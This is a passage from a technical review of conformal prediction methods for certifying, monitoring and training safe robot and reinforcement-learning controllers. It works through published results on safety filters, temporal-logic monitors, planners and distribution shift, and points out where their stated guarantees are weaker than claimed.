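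The second verification is essential because random errors partly cancel over a run, whereas a learned policy can push in the same direction at every step. The trained policy here came to choose corrections mostly near the edge of the permitted range. That range had also been found by enlarging it until verification failed, which is another form of selection.

The paper's "robustness" score is −1 for any run that violates the formula and otherwise measures how far and how fast the robot got. The trained policy's lowest score, 0.221, is therefore not a safety margin. In 200 runs, the score averaged 0.78 for the trained policy and 0.76 for the original controller, a difference well within sampling error. Training could improve little because the permitted corrections were so small.

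### Certifying a policy together with its filter

The same kind of test can cover a policy and a learned shield, or safety filter, as one system. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) applied it to a simulated car that must overtake a vehicle ahead without hitting an oncoming one or leaving the road. A simple controller drives the car forward without trying to avoid the other vehicles. The filter consists of a backup policy, trained to stay safe, and a critic that estimates how far from failure the backup policy could keep the car from any state.

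The critic may overestimate the margin that the backup policy can achieve, so they calibrate it. From each of 10,000 runs they take one state, simulate the backup policy from there, and record how far the critic's estimate exceeded the margin the policy achieved. The conformal threshold of these errors serves as a safety allowance. At each step, the filter predicts the state that the simple controller would lead to and subtracts the allowance from the critic's estimate for that state. If the result is positive, the simple controller stays in control. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

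They trained five such filters from different random starting points and also combined them in an ensemble. The ensemble lets the simple controller drive if any one of the five results is positive. Otherwise it uses the backup policy of the filter with the highest result, and can choose a different one at every step. With δ = 0.06 and 50 test runs each, the violation rates were:

| System | Violations |
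|---|---|
| Simple controller alone | 46% |
| Five single filters | 8%, 22%, 2%, 4%, 6% |
| Ensemble, choosing again at every step | 4% |
| Ensemble, keeping its first choice until the danger passes | 6% |

Every filter helped, and the ensemble avoided the second filter's poor result without anyone having to identify that filter. The ensembles and the better single filters differ by only a few runs in 50, which is too little to rank them.

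Calibrating the critics doesn't by itself give a bound for the ensemble. Each allowance is large enough in 94 per cent of cases, but the ensemble acts on the most favourable of five estimates, and any of the five may be wrong. Violations did not fall steadily as δ was lowered, although this should have made the filters safer. Tabbara and colleagues attribute the result partly to the small number of runs and partly to the backup policies, which had trained mostly on states close to danger and took over much earlier at lower δ.

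They therefore add a second phase, in which they freeze the complete system and test it on fresh runs. They state that if k of N runs fail, the probability of a safe run follows a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. Their proof sets the miscoverage level from the observed k, but the conformal argument requires a level fixed in advance. Also, a frozen system's true probability of a safe run is a single number with no distribution. However, the 5th percentile of that Beta distribution is exactly the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, so it is valid as a confidence limit. For the ensemble's two failures in 50 runs, the limit is 87.9 per cent.

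### Approving policies from a population

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for approving trained policies in simulated industrial processes. For each policy, the method searches for conditions that bring it close to failure, such as particular combinations of sensor noise and delay, and a network estimates the risk from the results. The rule then approves the policy, rejects it or abstains, in which case a conventional controller runs the plant.

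The calibration examples are 500 other policies with measured failure rates, so the guarantee concerns a policy drawn at random from the same population. The probability that such a policy is unsafe and gets approved is at most 10 per cent. This implies little about the particular policy under review. The bound is also loose, because if fewer than a tenth of all policies were unsafe, a rule that approved every policy would satisfy it. The measured results are more informative. Of the approved policies, 4.4 per cent were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best alternative, and the rule reached a decision in 88.6 per cent of cases.

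### Monitoring a run in progress

Even a correct 95 per cent certificate allows one delivery in twenty to fail. A runtime monitor is meant to detect a failing delivery while there is still time to act. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) proposes two monitors, both of which use a network to predict the remaining states from the run so far.

The direct monitor joins the recorded part of the run to the predicted part and computes the robustness of the result. Its nonconformity score is the predicted robustness minus the true robustness, so a large score means the prediction was too high. Suppose the monitor checks a new delivery by the robot after 30 seconds, and the threshold C from past deliveries is 0.22. If the predicted robustness is 0.35, subtracting C gives a lower bound of 0.13, and the monitor clears the delivery. If the prediction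 is 0.15, the bound is −0.07 and the monitor can't clear the delivery, although it may still satisfy the specification.

The indirect monitor puts a circle around every predicted position and uses the worst case within each circle. For example, the predicted distance to the nearest person might be 1.3 m at 45 seconds, with a radius of 0.5 m, and 0.9 m at 52 seconds, with a radius of 0.6 m. The worst-case distances are then 0.8 m and 0.3 m, so the margins over the required 0.5 m are 0.3 and −0.2. The usual minimum and maximum rules combine these margins into a lower bound for the whole formula. Any formula can be rewritten without "not", and this step is needed first because "not" would turn a lower bound into an upper one.

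The indirect monitor shows the engineers that the possible violation is at 52 seconds and concerns a person, not the dock, while the direct monitor gives only the total. But the indirect monitor needs circles that hold at all future steps simultaneously, and the original version divides δ among the steps. For 200 steps and δ = 0.05, this requires at least 3,999 calibration runs instead of 19.

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues tested both monitors on a simulated F-16 fighter that must stay above 750 m for the next two seconds. With 5,680 calibration flights, the direct bound held in 96 of 100 test flights. The indirect bounds were visibly looser. No flight that either monitor cleared went too low, although a monitor that cleared no flights would also have passed that check. For a simulated self-driving car, they had only 200 calibration runs, which was too few for the indirect monitor. The direct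 bound held in 95 of 100 tests for each of two controllers.

Dividing δ is only one reason the indirect bound is loose. In a later F-16 example, Lindemann and colleagues avoided the division by giving each flight a single score for all its steps. The indirect bound still held far more often than the required 95 per cent, because it is calculated as if every prediction were wrong in the worst direction at once. The direct bound held in 93.4 per cent of 500 trials, slightly below the target, but the shortfall could be due to chance.

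### What clearance means

The guarantee is that the probability of a delivery being cleared and then violating the formula is at most 5 per cent. This probability is taken over all deliveries, so a cleared delivery may have less than a 95 per cent chance of satisfying the formula. If the monitor clears only a fifth of deliveries, as many as a quarter of those could violate it.

The guarantee also applies only to a check at one fixed time. A robot that checks ten times a second could be wrongly cleared at any check, so the probability of at least one error can be well above 5 per cent. Engineers can handle this the same way as errors along a trajectory, by giving each calibration run a single score for its most optimistic prediction over all the checks.

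### Predicting robustness from the current state

Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi (2022), in *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes*, predict robustness directly from the current state, without first predicting a trajectory. Their network outputs a low and a high estimate of the future trajectory's robustness, and conformalized quantile regression adjusts the interval between them. They label the state "safe" if the interval is entirely above zero, "unsafe" if it is entirely below, and "risky" if it contains zero. They train the network on 50 simulated futures from each of several thousand states. A prediction takes microseconds on a graphics processor.

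The test systems for the method included a model of automated anaesthesia. For the requirement that the patient's state stay within safe limits, the monitor's label matched that of a large simulation in 83 per cent of states. In 14.5 per cent, the monitor output "risky" where the simulation gave a definite label. In the remaining 2.5 per cent, it output "safe" for a state that was unsafe or risky. The intervals were 2.7 times as wide as they needed to be.

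Cairoli and colleagues wanted an interval with the required coverage from every state, but quantile regression with a conformal correction achieves that coverage only on average over states. The monitor can therefore be unreliable in the states that matter most.

A monitor of this kind works for a single formula, whereas Lindemann, Qin and colleagues can reuse their trajectory predictor when the formula changes. Cairoli and colleagues propose two ways to combine existing monitors for a formula such as "keep your distance and dock in time". One takes the union of the two intervals, which can reduce coverage, although they state that it keeps the original level. Suppose the robot gets too close to someone in 5 per cent of deliveries and misses its deadline in a different 5 per cent, and both monitors predict small positive margins every time. Each interval contains the robustness of its own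 formula in 95 per cent of deliveries, but their union contains the robustness of the combined formula in only 90 per cent. The other method combines the two predictions, then calibrates the result on runs scored with the combined formula, which restores the guarantee without retraining.

A single interval also describes the robustness poorly when the future can go in two very different ways. If a pedestrian will either let the robot pass or block its way to the dock, the robustness might be near 0.5 or near −8, and an interval that covers both cases also includes all the values in between. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) extends the method to such cases.

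### Warnings with a guaranteed miss rate

A person supervising the robot may care less about a bound on robustness than about being warned before something goes wrong. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, guarantee that at most a fraction ε of unsafe situations occur without a warning. They calibrate only on situations that turned out to be unsafe.

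Suppose the engineers have records of 39 deliveries in which the robot came too close to someone. For each one, they note the smallest distance the robot's network predicted beforehand. With ε = 0.05, the threshold is the 38th smallest of these distances, since ⌈40 × 0.95⌉ = 38. This is the second largest, say 0.9 m. The robot then gives a warning whenever it predicts a distance of 0.9 m or less. By the rank argument, the smallest predicted distance in a new unsafe delivery exceeds the threshold with probability at most 2/40.

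The smallest usable sample is about 1/ε, which is 19 unsafe examples for a 5 per cent miss rate. Luo and colleagues contrast this with ordinary statistical guarantees, which they say need on the order of 1/ε² examples. That figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The exact calculation again gives only 59, so the conformal method needs about a third as many examples, but its guarantee is only marginal.

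They argue that a marginal guarantee is enough for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but less reassuring for a company that uses the same threshold across a fleet. They consider the variation between calibration sets small. On one set of driving data with ε = 0.06, though, the miss rate had a variance of 0.0014, or a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. A threshold one standard deviation worse than average would miss nearly one unsafe situation in ten.

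Because the threshold depends only on unsafe examples, the guarantee holds even if danger becomes more or less common, provided the unsafe situations stay similar. For the same reason, it does not limit how often the alarm sounds in safe situations. An alarm that sounds at random 95 per cent of the time misses only 5 per cent of unsafe situations. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this with an alarm that warns when a robot gripper is about to drop an object. With a good predictor and ε = 0.05, the system missed 5 per cent of failures and gave false alarms in 11 per cent of successful grasps. When they replaced the predictor with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but the false-alarm rate rose to 90–95 per cent.

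Having too few unsafe examples has a similar effect. Luo and colleagues prove that a warning rule based on ranking T unsafe examples must give false alarms in at least 1 − (T + 1)ε of safe situations. With ten examples and ε = 0.05, this minimum is 45 per cent, however good the predictor.

In the driving experiments, with 50 to 70 unsafe examples, the false-alarm rate was well below 1 per cent. Whether that is low enough depends on how rare unsafe situations are. For example, if one delivery in a thousand is unsafe, 100,000 deliveries include 100 unsafe ones, and the robot gives a warning in about 95 of them. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would add 999 false warnings in the safe deliveries. A robot that stopped at every warning would then make about ten unnecessary stops for each justified one.

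## Using conformal prediction sets to choose and train actions

A conformal prediction set gives the size of the areas where people might go, so a robot can often steer around those areas instead of stopping at every warning. Engineers can also use these sets during training to make the finished policy easier to certify.

### Keeping clear of a forecast

The split conformal procedure gave the delivery robot a radius C, with 95 per cent coverage, for its one-second forecasts of a pedestrian's position. The robot must stay at least 0.5 m from the pedestrian but has only the forecast to plan with, so it plans to be at least 0.5 + C metres from the forecast position at the forecast time. With the 0.83 m radius from the 19 calibration deliveries, this distance is 1.33 m. Engineers call adding such a margin constraint tightening.

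The safety proof is the triangle inequality. If the pedestrian is within C metres of the forecast, then

distance(robot, person) ≥ distance(robot, forecast) − distance(forecast, person) ≥ (0.5 + C) − C = 0.5.

The robot therefore keeps its distance whenever the circle contains the pedestrian, which happens with probability at least 95 per cent.

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, build this rule into model predictive control (MPC). An MPC robot plans several seconds ahead, carries out only the first action, and then plans again with new forecasts. The safety proof for a whole run therefore uses only the radius for the first step of each plan. If every next-step forecast is off by no more than its radius, the robot is safe at every step. The radii for later steps help the planner avoid paths that lead to a dead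 end. The method also works for other requirements whose margin changes by at most L for each metre the person moves. The planner must then keep a margin of at least L × C at the forecast position.

For the guarantee to hold, the calibration walks and the new walk must be exchangeable, and people must walk as they would have without the robot, which is doubtful at close range. The planner must also find a plan at every step, and the robot must move exactly as its model predicts and measure everyone's current position correctly.

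The planner can easily fail to find a plan. On a pavement 2 m wide, a person in the middle leaves 1 m on each side, so a robot that needs 1.33 m can't get past. It can wait, but if the person walks towards it, the circle will eventually cover the spot where it is standing. A weaker guarantee holds even then. The probability that the planner has a plan at every step and the robot still gets too close is at most 5 per cent. Among the runs that always had a plan, the proportion in which the robot gets too close can be higher than 5 per cent, as with deliveries that a monitor has cleared.

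Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that spends 30 seconds at an intersection with four pedestrians and plans twice a second. They departed from the theorem in three ways. With only 1,500 calibration runs, they divided δ = 0.05 among 30 steps, although the run has 60, so the proof would give a 90 per cent guarantee for the full run. For each forecast length, they used the smallest radius found at any time in the run. They also let the planner violate the tightened constraint with a penalty, because their model of the car didn't quite match the simulator.

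The car got too close to someone in one of 100 test runs. The Clopper–Pearson method puts the violation rate below 4.7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The test, rather than the theorem, therefore provides good support for the 95 per cent safety figure for this car.

In a simpler simulation with three pedestrians and 20 steps, the errors of all the forecasts made at the start stayed within their radii in 498 of 500 runs (99.6 per cent), so, as before, dividing δ made the circles larger than necessary. Replanning at every step lowered the average of the quantity being minimised, which mostly measures speed, by 11 per cent compared with following the first plan to the end.

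### When a safe place stops looking safe

New forecasts can rule out a plan that looked sound earlier. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) gives an example with a robot that must reach a target among three pedestrians. The earlier controller classified the target as safe at time 0 but unsafe at time 2, which left it without a plan. The paper's controller classified the target as safe throughout and had a safe path that reached it at time 20.

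The planner can avoid this problem by keeping the old circles. Suppose the first forecast puts a pedestrian in a circle beside a doorway, and two seconds later, a new forecast for the same moment gives a circle that covers the doorway. If both circles contain the pedestrian's true position, the pedestrian must be where they overlap, so the doorway is still safe. The planner can therefore use any spot outside at least one of the circles issued for that moment. Every earlier plan remains available as long as all the circles are correct. If a plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step with probability at least 1 − δ.

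This requires a stronger calibration, because the circles must hold for every forecast the robot makes of every future moment. In a 600-step delivery, that is about 180,000 forecasts for each pedestrian. Scoring each run by its largest error still requires only 19 runs at δ = 0.05, but that error will usually be larger with so many forecasts.

### Planning for a whole formula

The requirement "stay 0.5 m away" applies to each step separately. Other STL formulas relate different steps, so both the planner and a robustness-based reward have to account for earlier steps.

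In *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) plan for such formulas. As in the indirect monitor, they use each predicate's worst value within the circles. They then add a yes-or-no variable for each predicate at each step, and constraints that encode "and", "or", "always" and "eventually". For the delivery robot's two predicates, this adds about 1,200 variables. A solver looks for actions that minimize the planning objective while making the whole formula true. If the other agents stay within their circles, every predicate that the plan relies on is true, so the run satisfies the formula.

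The score for each calibration run is again its largest error, here across all people and steps. The method first divides each error by the largest training error for the same person and step, which serves the same purpose as the optimised weights of Cleaveland and colleagues. In one comparison, this scaling gave similar regions in 0.007 seconds, while optimising the weights took 2.82 seconds.

Both test problems used δ = 0.15. In the first, a heater had to keep a hall within 5°C of two meeting rooms for an hour, while people in those rooms adjusted the temperature there. In the second, a robot had to stay within 2 m of a leader, avoid obstacles and reach a final area on time. Each row of the table covers 1,000 attempts, and the satisfaction rate is calculated only over those in which the planner found a first plan.

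| Problem | Planning | Had a first plan | Satisfied the formula | Computing time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating, lowest energy | Once | 1,000 | 95.5% | 0.15 s |
| Heating, lowest energy | Every step | 999 | 98.7% | 5.9 s |
| Heating, highest robustness | Once | 927 | 100% | 1.8 s |
| Heating, highest robustness | Every step | 923 | 96.4% | 147 s |
| Following a leader | Once | 1,000 | 100% | 0.7 s |
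| Following a leader | Every step | 1,000 | 100% | 14.8 s |

All the rates are above the required 85 per cent. In the heating problem with planning at every step, the satisfaction rate equals the share of runs in which the planner always had a plan, so the failures there seem to come from missing plans rather than wrong forecasts. Yu and colleagues attribute the lower rate in the fourth row to the solver's trouble with the harder optimisation problem.

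Computation seriously limits this method because the problem is NP-hard in general. The planner also keeps all the old circles, so at step k it has about k + 1 times as many of the most difficult constraints. The leader-following robot had about 20 steps of one second each. The delivery robot has 600 steps with a tenth of a second for each, which looks infeasible for this method without a much shorter planning horizon.

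### A learned filter for a learned policy

These planners replace the learned policy. A safety filter keeps it and changes its actions only where necessary. Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023), in *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, train a second network to do this. At each step, a program simulates where the original policy would take the robot over the next seven steps. The filter network receives this path, the forecasts for the other agents and the conformal radii, and outputs a new series of actions. Its training problem is to

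minimise the squared distance between the original and the filtered path, subject to distance(filtered path, forecast) ≥ C + 0.5 at every step.

If the network always met this constraint, the triangle inequality would apply as before. But training replaces the constraint with a penalty, so the trained network is not guaranteed to meet it in a new situation. Strawn and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only under idealised assumptions.

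The calibration set is also too small for the stated guarantee. They divide δ = 0.01 among 80 steps, which requires at least 7,999 calibration runs, but they collected 1,000. With so few runs, their formula would give an infinite radius. A thousand runs are enough to cover the seven steps of a single forecast, so the finite radii they report can support at most a guarantee for one forecast.

The filter did help in simulation. These results are from 1,000 runs of each controller among four other moving agents. GA3C is a learned policy, and ORCA is a more cautious rule-based method.

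| Controller | Collisions | Ran out of time | Average time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA3C | 49 | 14 | 7.5 s |
| GA3C with filter | 10 | 8 | 8.3 s |
| ORCA | 3 | 27 | 8.7 s |
| ORCA with filter | 2 | 15 | 8.4 s |

The filter removed four-fifths of GA3C's collisions and made it about 10 per cent slower. Plain ORCA had fewer collisions than the filtered GA3C, but it ran out of time more than three times as often. When Strawn and colleagues replaced the conformal radii with ones based on a normal distribution, the filtered GA3C took 10.1 seconds on average to reach its goal.

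### Training a policy to be certifiable

All the earlier methods in this section assume that the robot's motion is predictable and that only people are unpredictable. Ma and colleagues drop this assumption in ReCORS, which learns a policy together with a model of the robot's motion, then uses conformal prediction to bound the model's errors.

The model is a network that predicts a single next state from a state and an action. After training, the engineers certify the frozen policy as follows.

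1. From a start state, apply the policy and the model in turn to get a predicted path of K steps.
2. Compare predicted and actual paths in 1,000 calibration runs, and compute a conformal radius for each step. With probability at least 90 per cent, a new run stays within these radii at all K steps.
3. For each of 2,000 new start states, draw the predicted path with its radii. The result is a tube that probably contains the real run.
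4. Check whether any part of the tube touches an unsafe state, and count the start states whose tubes are clear.

The fourth step is a reachability check that uses the tube in place of the reachable set (the states the robot could be in after each number of steps). If the limits apply to each coordinate separately, such as a maximum angle and a maximum position, the check is simple arithmetic. For other limits, the engineers can use a program for verifying neural networks. Unlike the bounds in exhaustive verification, the tube doesn't accumulate looseness from step to step, because each radius comes from the error measured after that number of steps.

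An ordinary policy often produces tubes that are too wide or too close to danger, so ReCORS changes the training in three ways.

The motion model gives more weight to errors in the quantities that matter for safety. For a pole balanced on a cart, with limits of 0.2 radians on the angle and 2.4 m on the position, the formula weights squared errors in the angle by 36, in the position by 2 and in the speeds by 1. (This counts the limits at each end as separate constraints.)

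A further network learns to estimate the conformal radii. PPO improves a policy by following gradients, which measure how a small change in each coefficient would affect the result, and the usual way of computing a radius, by sorting scores and picking one, gives no useful gradient. Training penalizes the extra network for large radii and for covering too few of the real next states. The network is used only during training, and the final certificate uses ordinary conformal radii from separate runs.

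The policy's objective then combines the usual reward with a penalty for the most dangerous point in any tube. Another term is meant to reward policies that become safer towards the end of the horizon, but the printed formula has the opposite sign and would reward policies that become less safe. Training starts with a short horizon and adds a step when the tubes are clear and cover enough of the data, or after a fixed number of rounds.

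Ma and colleagues compared ReCORS with five other safe reinforcement learning methods on seven simulated tasks: cart-pole, lane following, a two-dimensional drone under each of two kinds of limit, a three-dimensional drone, a car driving to a goal, and a running robot called HalfCheetah. They certified every method's policies in the same way. On cart-pole, ReCORS had a high bound for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds), while none of the other methods had a useful bound beyond 20 steps (one second).

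Some drones trained by other methods had bounds that lasted about as long, but they had learned to hover in place and earned almost no reward. On other tasks, including HalfCheetah, some other methods earned more reward than ReCORS but had much worse safety bounds. ReCORS policies rarely broke their limits in runs far longer than the certified horizon. Removing the extra weight on safety-critical errors made the bounds worse in both tasks where Ma and colleagues tried it.

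### What the ReCORS bound is worth

The theorem combines the share of clear tubes with the reliability of the tubes. If V of N start states have clear tubes, it states that

P(safe run) ≥ (V/N − √(ln(2/β)/(2N))) (1 − δ)(1 − β),

where δ is the miscoverage level of the tubes and β the permitted probability of an unlucky sample of start states. With N = 2,000, δ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the square root is 0.030. Even if all 2,000 tubes are clear, the bound is 0.970 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.83. A policy with a perfect record could thus still fail in one run out of six, as far as this theorem is concerned.

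The proof also assumes that the tubes are reliable for every fixed start state, but split conformal calibration guarantees this only on average over start states. The tubes might be reliable for start states that fail the check and much less reliable for those that pass. (The theorem as printed assumes that each tube avoids the unsafe states with probability 1 − δ, which is what the check is supposed to determine. The proof instead needs the real run to stay inside its tube.)

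A run can be unsafe only if its tube touches an unsafe state or the run leaves its tube. If a share v of all start states have clear tubes, the probability of a safe run is therefore at least v − δ, which replaces the bound v(1 − δ). For v = 0.97, the new bound is 0.870 and the old one is 0.873. For v = 0.5, they are 0.40 and 0.45, so the premise behind the old bound matters more for policies with many failed checks.

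The average also covers the choice of calibration runs. One version of ReCORS uses 100 of the 1,000 runs to choose weights for the time steps and 900 to compute the radii. With 900 runs, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that at most 11.7 per cent of runs leave their tubes. If all 2,000 tubes checked were clear, the exact binomial calculation gives the same confidence that at least 99.85 per cent of all tubes are clear. Together, these two bounds give a safety probability of at least 88 per cent with 90 per cent confidence. This is higher than the theorem's figure and doesn't need the doubtful premise.

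Direct testing can still do far better. If all 1,000 calibration runs were safe, Clopper–Pearson would give a safety probability of at least 99.7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The tubes are therefore a poor way to certify a finished policy when engineers can count its safe runs. They are more useful before a run, to show which start states look dangerous, and during training, to guide the policy towards safer behaviour. Both uses require the robot's exact state, and Ma and colleagues call this requirement the most important open problem.

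### A conformal shield for an F-16 engine

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) uses a conformal margin to correct a trained policy during a run. The policy, trained with PPO, controls the throttle of a simulated F-16 fighter, which must reach a commanded airspeed, normally 500 feet per second. The STL formula requires the aircraft to stay within 5 per cent of the commanded airspeed for the last 10 seconds of a 60-second run. The simulation holds everything about the aircraft fixed except its speed and engine power.

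The shield predicts the speed a tenth of a second ahead with a linear formula,

next speed = a × speed + b × power + c × throttle + d,

and adds a conformal margin on both sides with a miscoverage level of 0.30. By applying the formula repeatedly, it looks six steps ahead. It considers every throttle setting within a fixed distance of the previous one and computes the worst robustness over the predicted range. If some settings keep this value positive, it applies the least restrictive of them. Otherwise it applies the setting with the highest value.

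Beirami and Islam compare this shield with the plain policy and with a "rule-based STL shield", which limits how fast the throttle can change but never evaluates the formula. All three always satisfied the formula in normal conditions, but the conformal shield took the longest to settle after a change of target, at 6.3 seconds compared with 2.3 for the plain policy.

They then made the conditions progressively harder. In the second-hardest case, the plain policy satisfied the formula in 18 of 20 runs, the rate limiter in 19 and the conformal shield in all 20. The hardest case had different aerodynamics, a throttle cap, noise, delays and a sudden change of target, and it allowed only a 2 per cent error over the last five seconds. With 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson intervals, the results were:

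| Controller | Runs that satisfied the formula | Interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 12 of 20 (60%) | 36–81% |
| PPO with rate limiter | 15 of 20 (75%) | 51–91% |
| PPO with conformal shield | 19 of 20 (95%) | 75–99.9% |

The conformal shield's advantage over the plain policy is probably real. If both had the same true rate, the chance of a difference this large would be about 2 per cent by Fisher's exact test. For the rate limiter, the chance is 18 per cent, so 20 runs are too few to show that the shield is better. The shield and the rate limiter also had the same mean robustness, 0.017. The shield was not tested without its conformal margin, so the improvement might come entirely from looking ahead.

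Beirami and Islam's calibration does not support their conclusion that the method provides a strong probabilistic guarantee under distribution shift. The margin comes from runs of the plain policy in normal conditions, but the hardest test changes the aerodynamics, noise and delays, so the prediction errors are no longer exchangeable. The algorithm allows for a larger margin to cover a limited amount of shift, but the paper does not state how much larger the margin was or how much shift it was meant to cover.

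The guarantee would be weak even in normal conditions. A single one-step prediction may miss in 30 per cent of cases. Over six steps, the permitted miss rates add up to 180 per cent, a bound that rules nothing out. If the misses were independent, all six predictions would hold only 12 per cent of the time. The one-step margin also doesn't cover the errors that build up when the shield feeds its own predictions back into the formula. If no throttle setting has a positive worst case, the shield applies one that hasn't been shown to be safe. The 19 successes out of 20 are evidence about this simulated engine under these particular disturbances, without a theorem to support them.

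### Staying safe while the model is still wrong

An experiment from July 2026 does isolate the effect of a conformal margin. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, want a robot to stay safe while it is still learning how it moves. They use a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero on its edge. An action is acceptable if

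h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(current state),

with γ = 0.7 in their experiments. A robot with h = 1 must therefore still have at least 0.3 after the next step. It may approach the edge but can never cross it, as long as it knows the next state exactly.

To account for errors in the robot's model, Zhou and colleagues add a margin S to the right-hand side of the condition, computed from how far off the model's past predictions of it were. At each step, a planner proposes an action, and the filter replaces it with the closest one that meets the stricter condition. This calculation is quick because the learned model is linear in the action.

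They tested the method on a cart with a pole and on a simulated drone, each with deliberately wrong starting values for its mass. The drone was also subject to wind. They ran the training 100 times for each and counted a run as safe only if the robot stayed in the safe region throughout every training episode.

| Method | Cart and pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| No barrier condition | 0% safe | 0% safe |
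| Barrier condition without margin | 19% safe | 0% safe |
| Barrier condition with conformal margin | 100% safe | 98% safe |

The last two rows differ only in the margin, and the gap between them is far too large to be due to chance, but the violations the margin prevented were small. Without the margin, the lowest value of h on the cart averaged −0.013, equivalent to a stationary cart 1.6 cm beyond its 2.5 m limit. Without any barrier condition, the average was −1.69, or about 1.6 m beyond the limit. Most of the protection therefore came from the barrier condition, and the margin covered the remaining model error.

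Zhou and colleagues also state a theorem that the condition holds with probability at least 98 per cent at each step. Ordinary conformal prediction can't provide this guarantee, because the robot's data change as it learns. They use an adaptive version that adjusts the margin after each miss, but this controls only the average miss rate over time. They also don't prove that an action within the motors' limits will always meet the condition. Their experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem, because they measure how many training runs had no violations from start to finish. However, the experiments were done only in simulation and for two simple safe regions.

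## When the policy changes the data it is judged on

Zhou and colleagues could not rely on ordinary conformal prediction because their robot's data changed as it learned. The same difficulty arises whenever engineers use a conformal bound to change what a robot does. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call it a "chicken-and-egg" problem. It follows from three premises:

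1. The calibration runs come from the policy the robot had at the time.
2. The bound from those runs alters the policy. For example, the delivery robot plans to stay 0.5 + C metres from each forecast position, so its route depends on C.
3. The altered policy takes the robot to other places at other speeds, where its camera records different images and people react differently.

New runs therefore have a different distribution from the calibration runs, so the two are not exchangeable and the rank argument no longer supports the bound. Collecting fresh calibration runs doesn't fix this, because they give a new C, which changes the policy again.

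Suppose the engineers recorded the 19 forecast errors listed earlier while the robot drove at walking pace. For δ = 0.1 the radius was 0.55 m. That radius leaves the robot plenty of room, so they let it drive faster. Pedestrians now swerve as it approaches, which adds 0.2 m to every forecast error. Only 15 of the 19 errors would then be within 0.55 m, instead of 18. The engineers can't discover this from the calibration data, because it doesn't include pedestrians reacting to a fast robot.

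A bound meant to make the robot more cautious can do even more damage. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case in which a single number x must not fall below zero. In the robot's model, x changes at the rate u, where u is the command. The true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the direction wrong. The calibration policy always commands −0.3, which makes x rise, and every run is safe. With 90 per cent probability, the model's error in a two-second run stays below 1.34.

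The engineers now add 1.34 as a margin to a control barrier condition like the one Zhou and colleagues used. The filter then issues a large positive command because the model predicts that this will raise x. The command actually lowers x, and every run leaves the safe region within 0.7 seconds. The model's error also exceeds 1.34 in every run, so coverage falls from 90 per cent to zero. Few models are this bad, but the example rules out any general guarantee for this procedure. To get one, engineers need a further assumption about how much a new policy can change the data.

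### Allowing for a bounded shift

The simplest assumption is a limit on the distance between the old and new distributions. One such distance, total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If it is at most 0.03, an event with a probability of 98 per cent in the old runs has a probability of at least 95 per cent in the new ones. A shift of 0.03 thus costs three percentage points of coverage, and the engineers can compensate by aiming three points higher. For a shift of at most ε, robust conformal prediction takes the score in position

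⌈(K+1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉.

With K = 199, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.03, the threshold is the 196th smallest score instead of the 190th. The smallest usable sample rises from 19 runs to 49. If ε reaches δ, the threshold is infinite for any number of runs.

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) applies a version of this correction to the direct and indirect monitors described earlier. This version, from earlier work by Cauchois and colleagues, covers a whole family of distances. The paper also uses the fact that the distance between old and new scores is never larger than the distance between the runs they are computed from. A useful ε has to describe the distance between scores, because the distance between runs can be useless. A robot that always drives 5 per cent faster than before never repeats an old run exactly, so the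 total variation between its old and new runs is 1, the maximum, even if the forecast errors have hardly changed.

Zhao and colleagues' main test uses a simulated Franka robot arm that carries a 3 cm box to a target. The STL formula requires the box to come within 0.9 m of a human inspector on the way, move no faster than 0.6 m/s while that close, and get within 0.2 m of the target. Between calibration and testing, they moved the range of starting positions by 1 cm in each horizontal direction. They used 1,500 calibration runs and δ = 0.2. For the direct monitor, they estimated a shift of 0.051, which moves the threshold from the 1,201st score to the 1,278th. For the indirect monitors, the estimate was 0.076, and the bounds held more often than the required 80 per cent. In a simpler example, they added artificial noise to a recorded F-16 flight and estimated a shift of 0.142. The robust direct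 monitor reached 80 per cent there, but the ordinary one did not.

These tests show that the correction works when ε is known. But Zhao and colleagues estimated ε from 800 runs in each condition, and engineers who already have 800 runs from the new condition could calibrate on those instead. In the robot-arm test, engineers could have bounded ε without any new runs. The starting positions fill a square 20 cm wide, and the old and new squares overlap in (19/20)² = 90.25 per cent of their area. The total variation between the old and new starting positions is therefore 0.0975, and if nothing else changed, the total variation between the old and new scores cannot be larger. Engineers have no such calculation for a policy that provokes new reactions from pedestrians.

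### Reweighting the old runs

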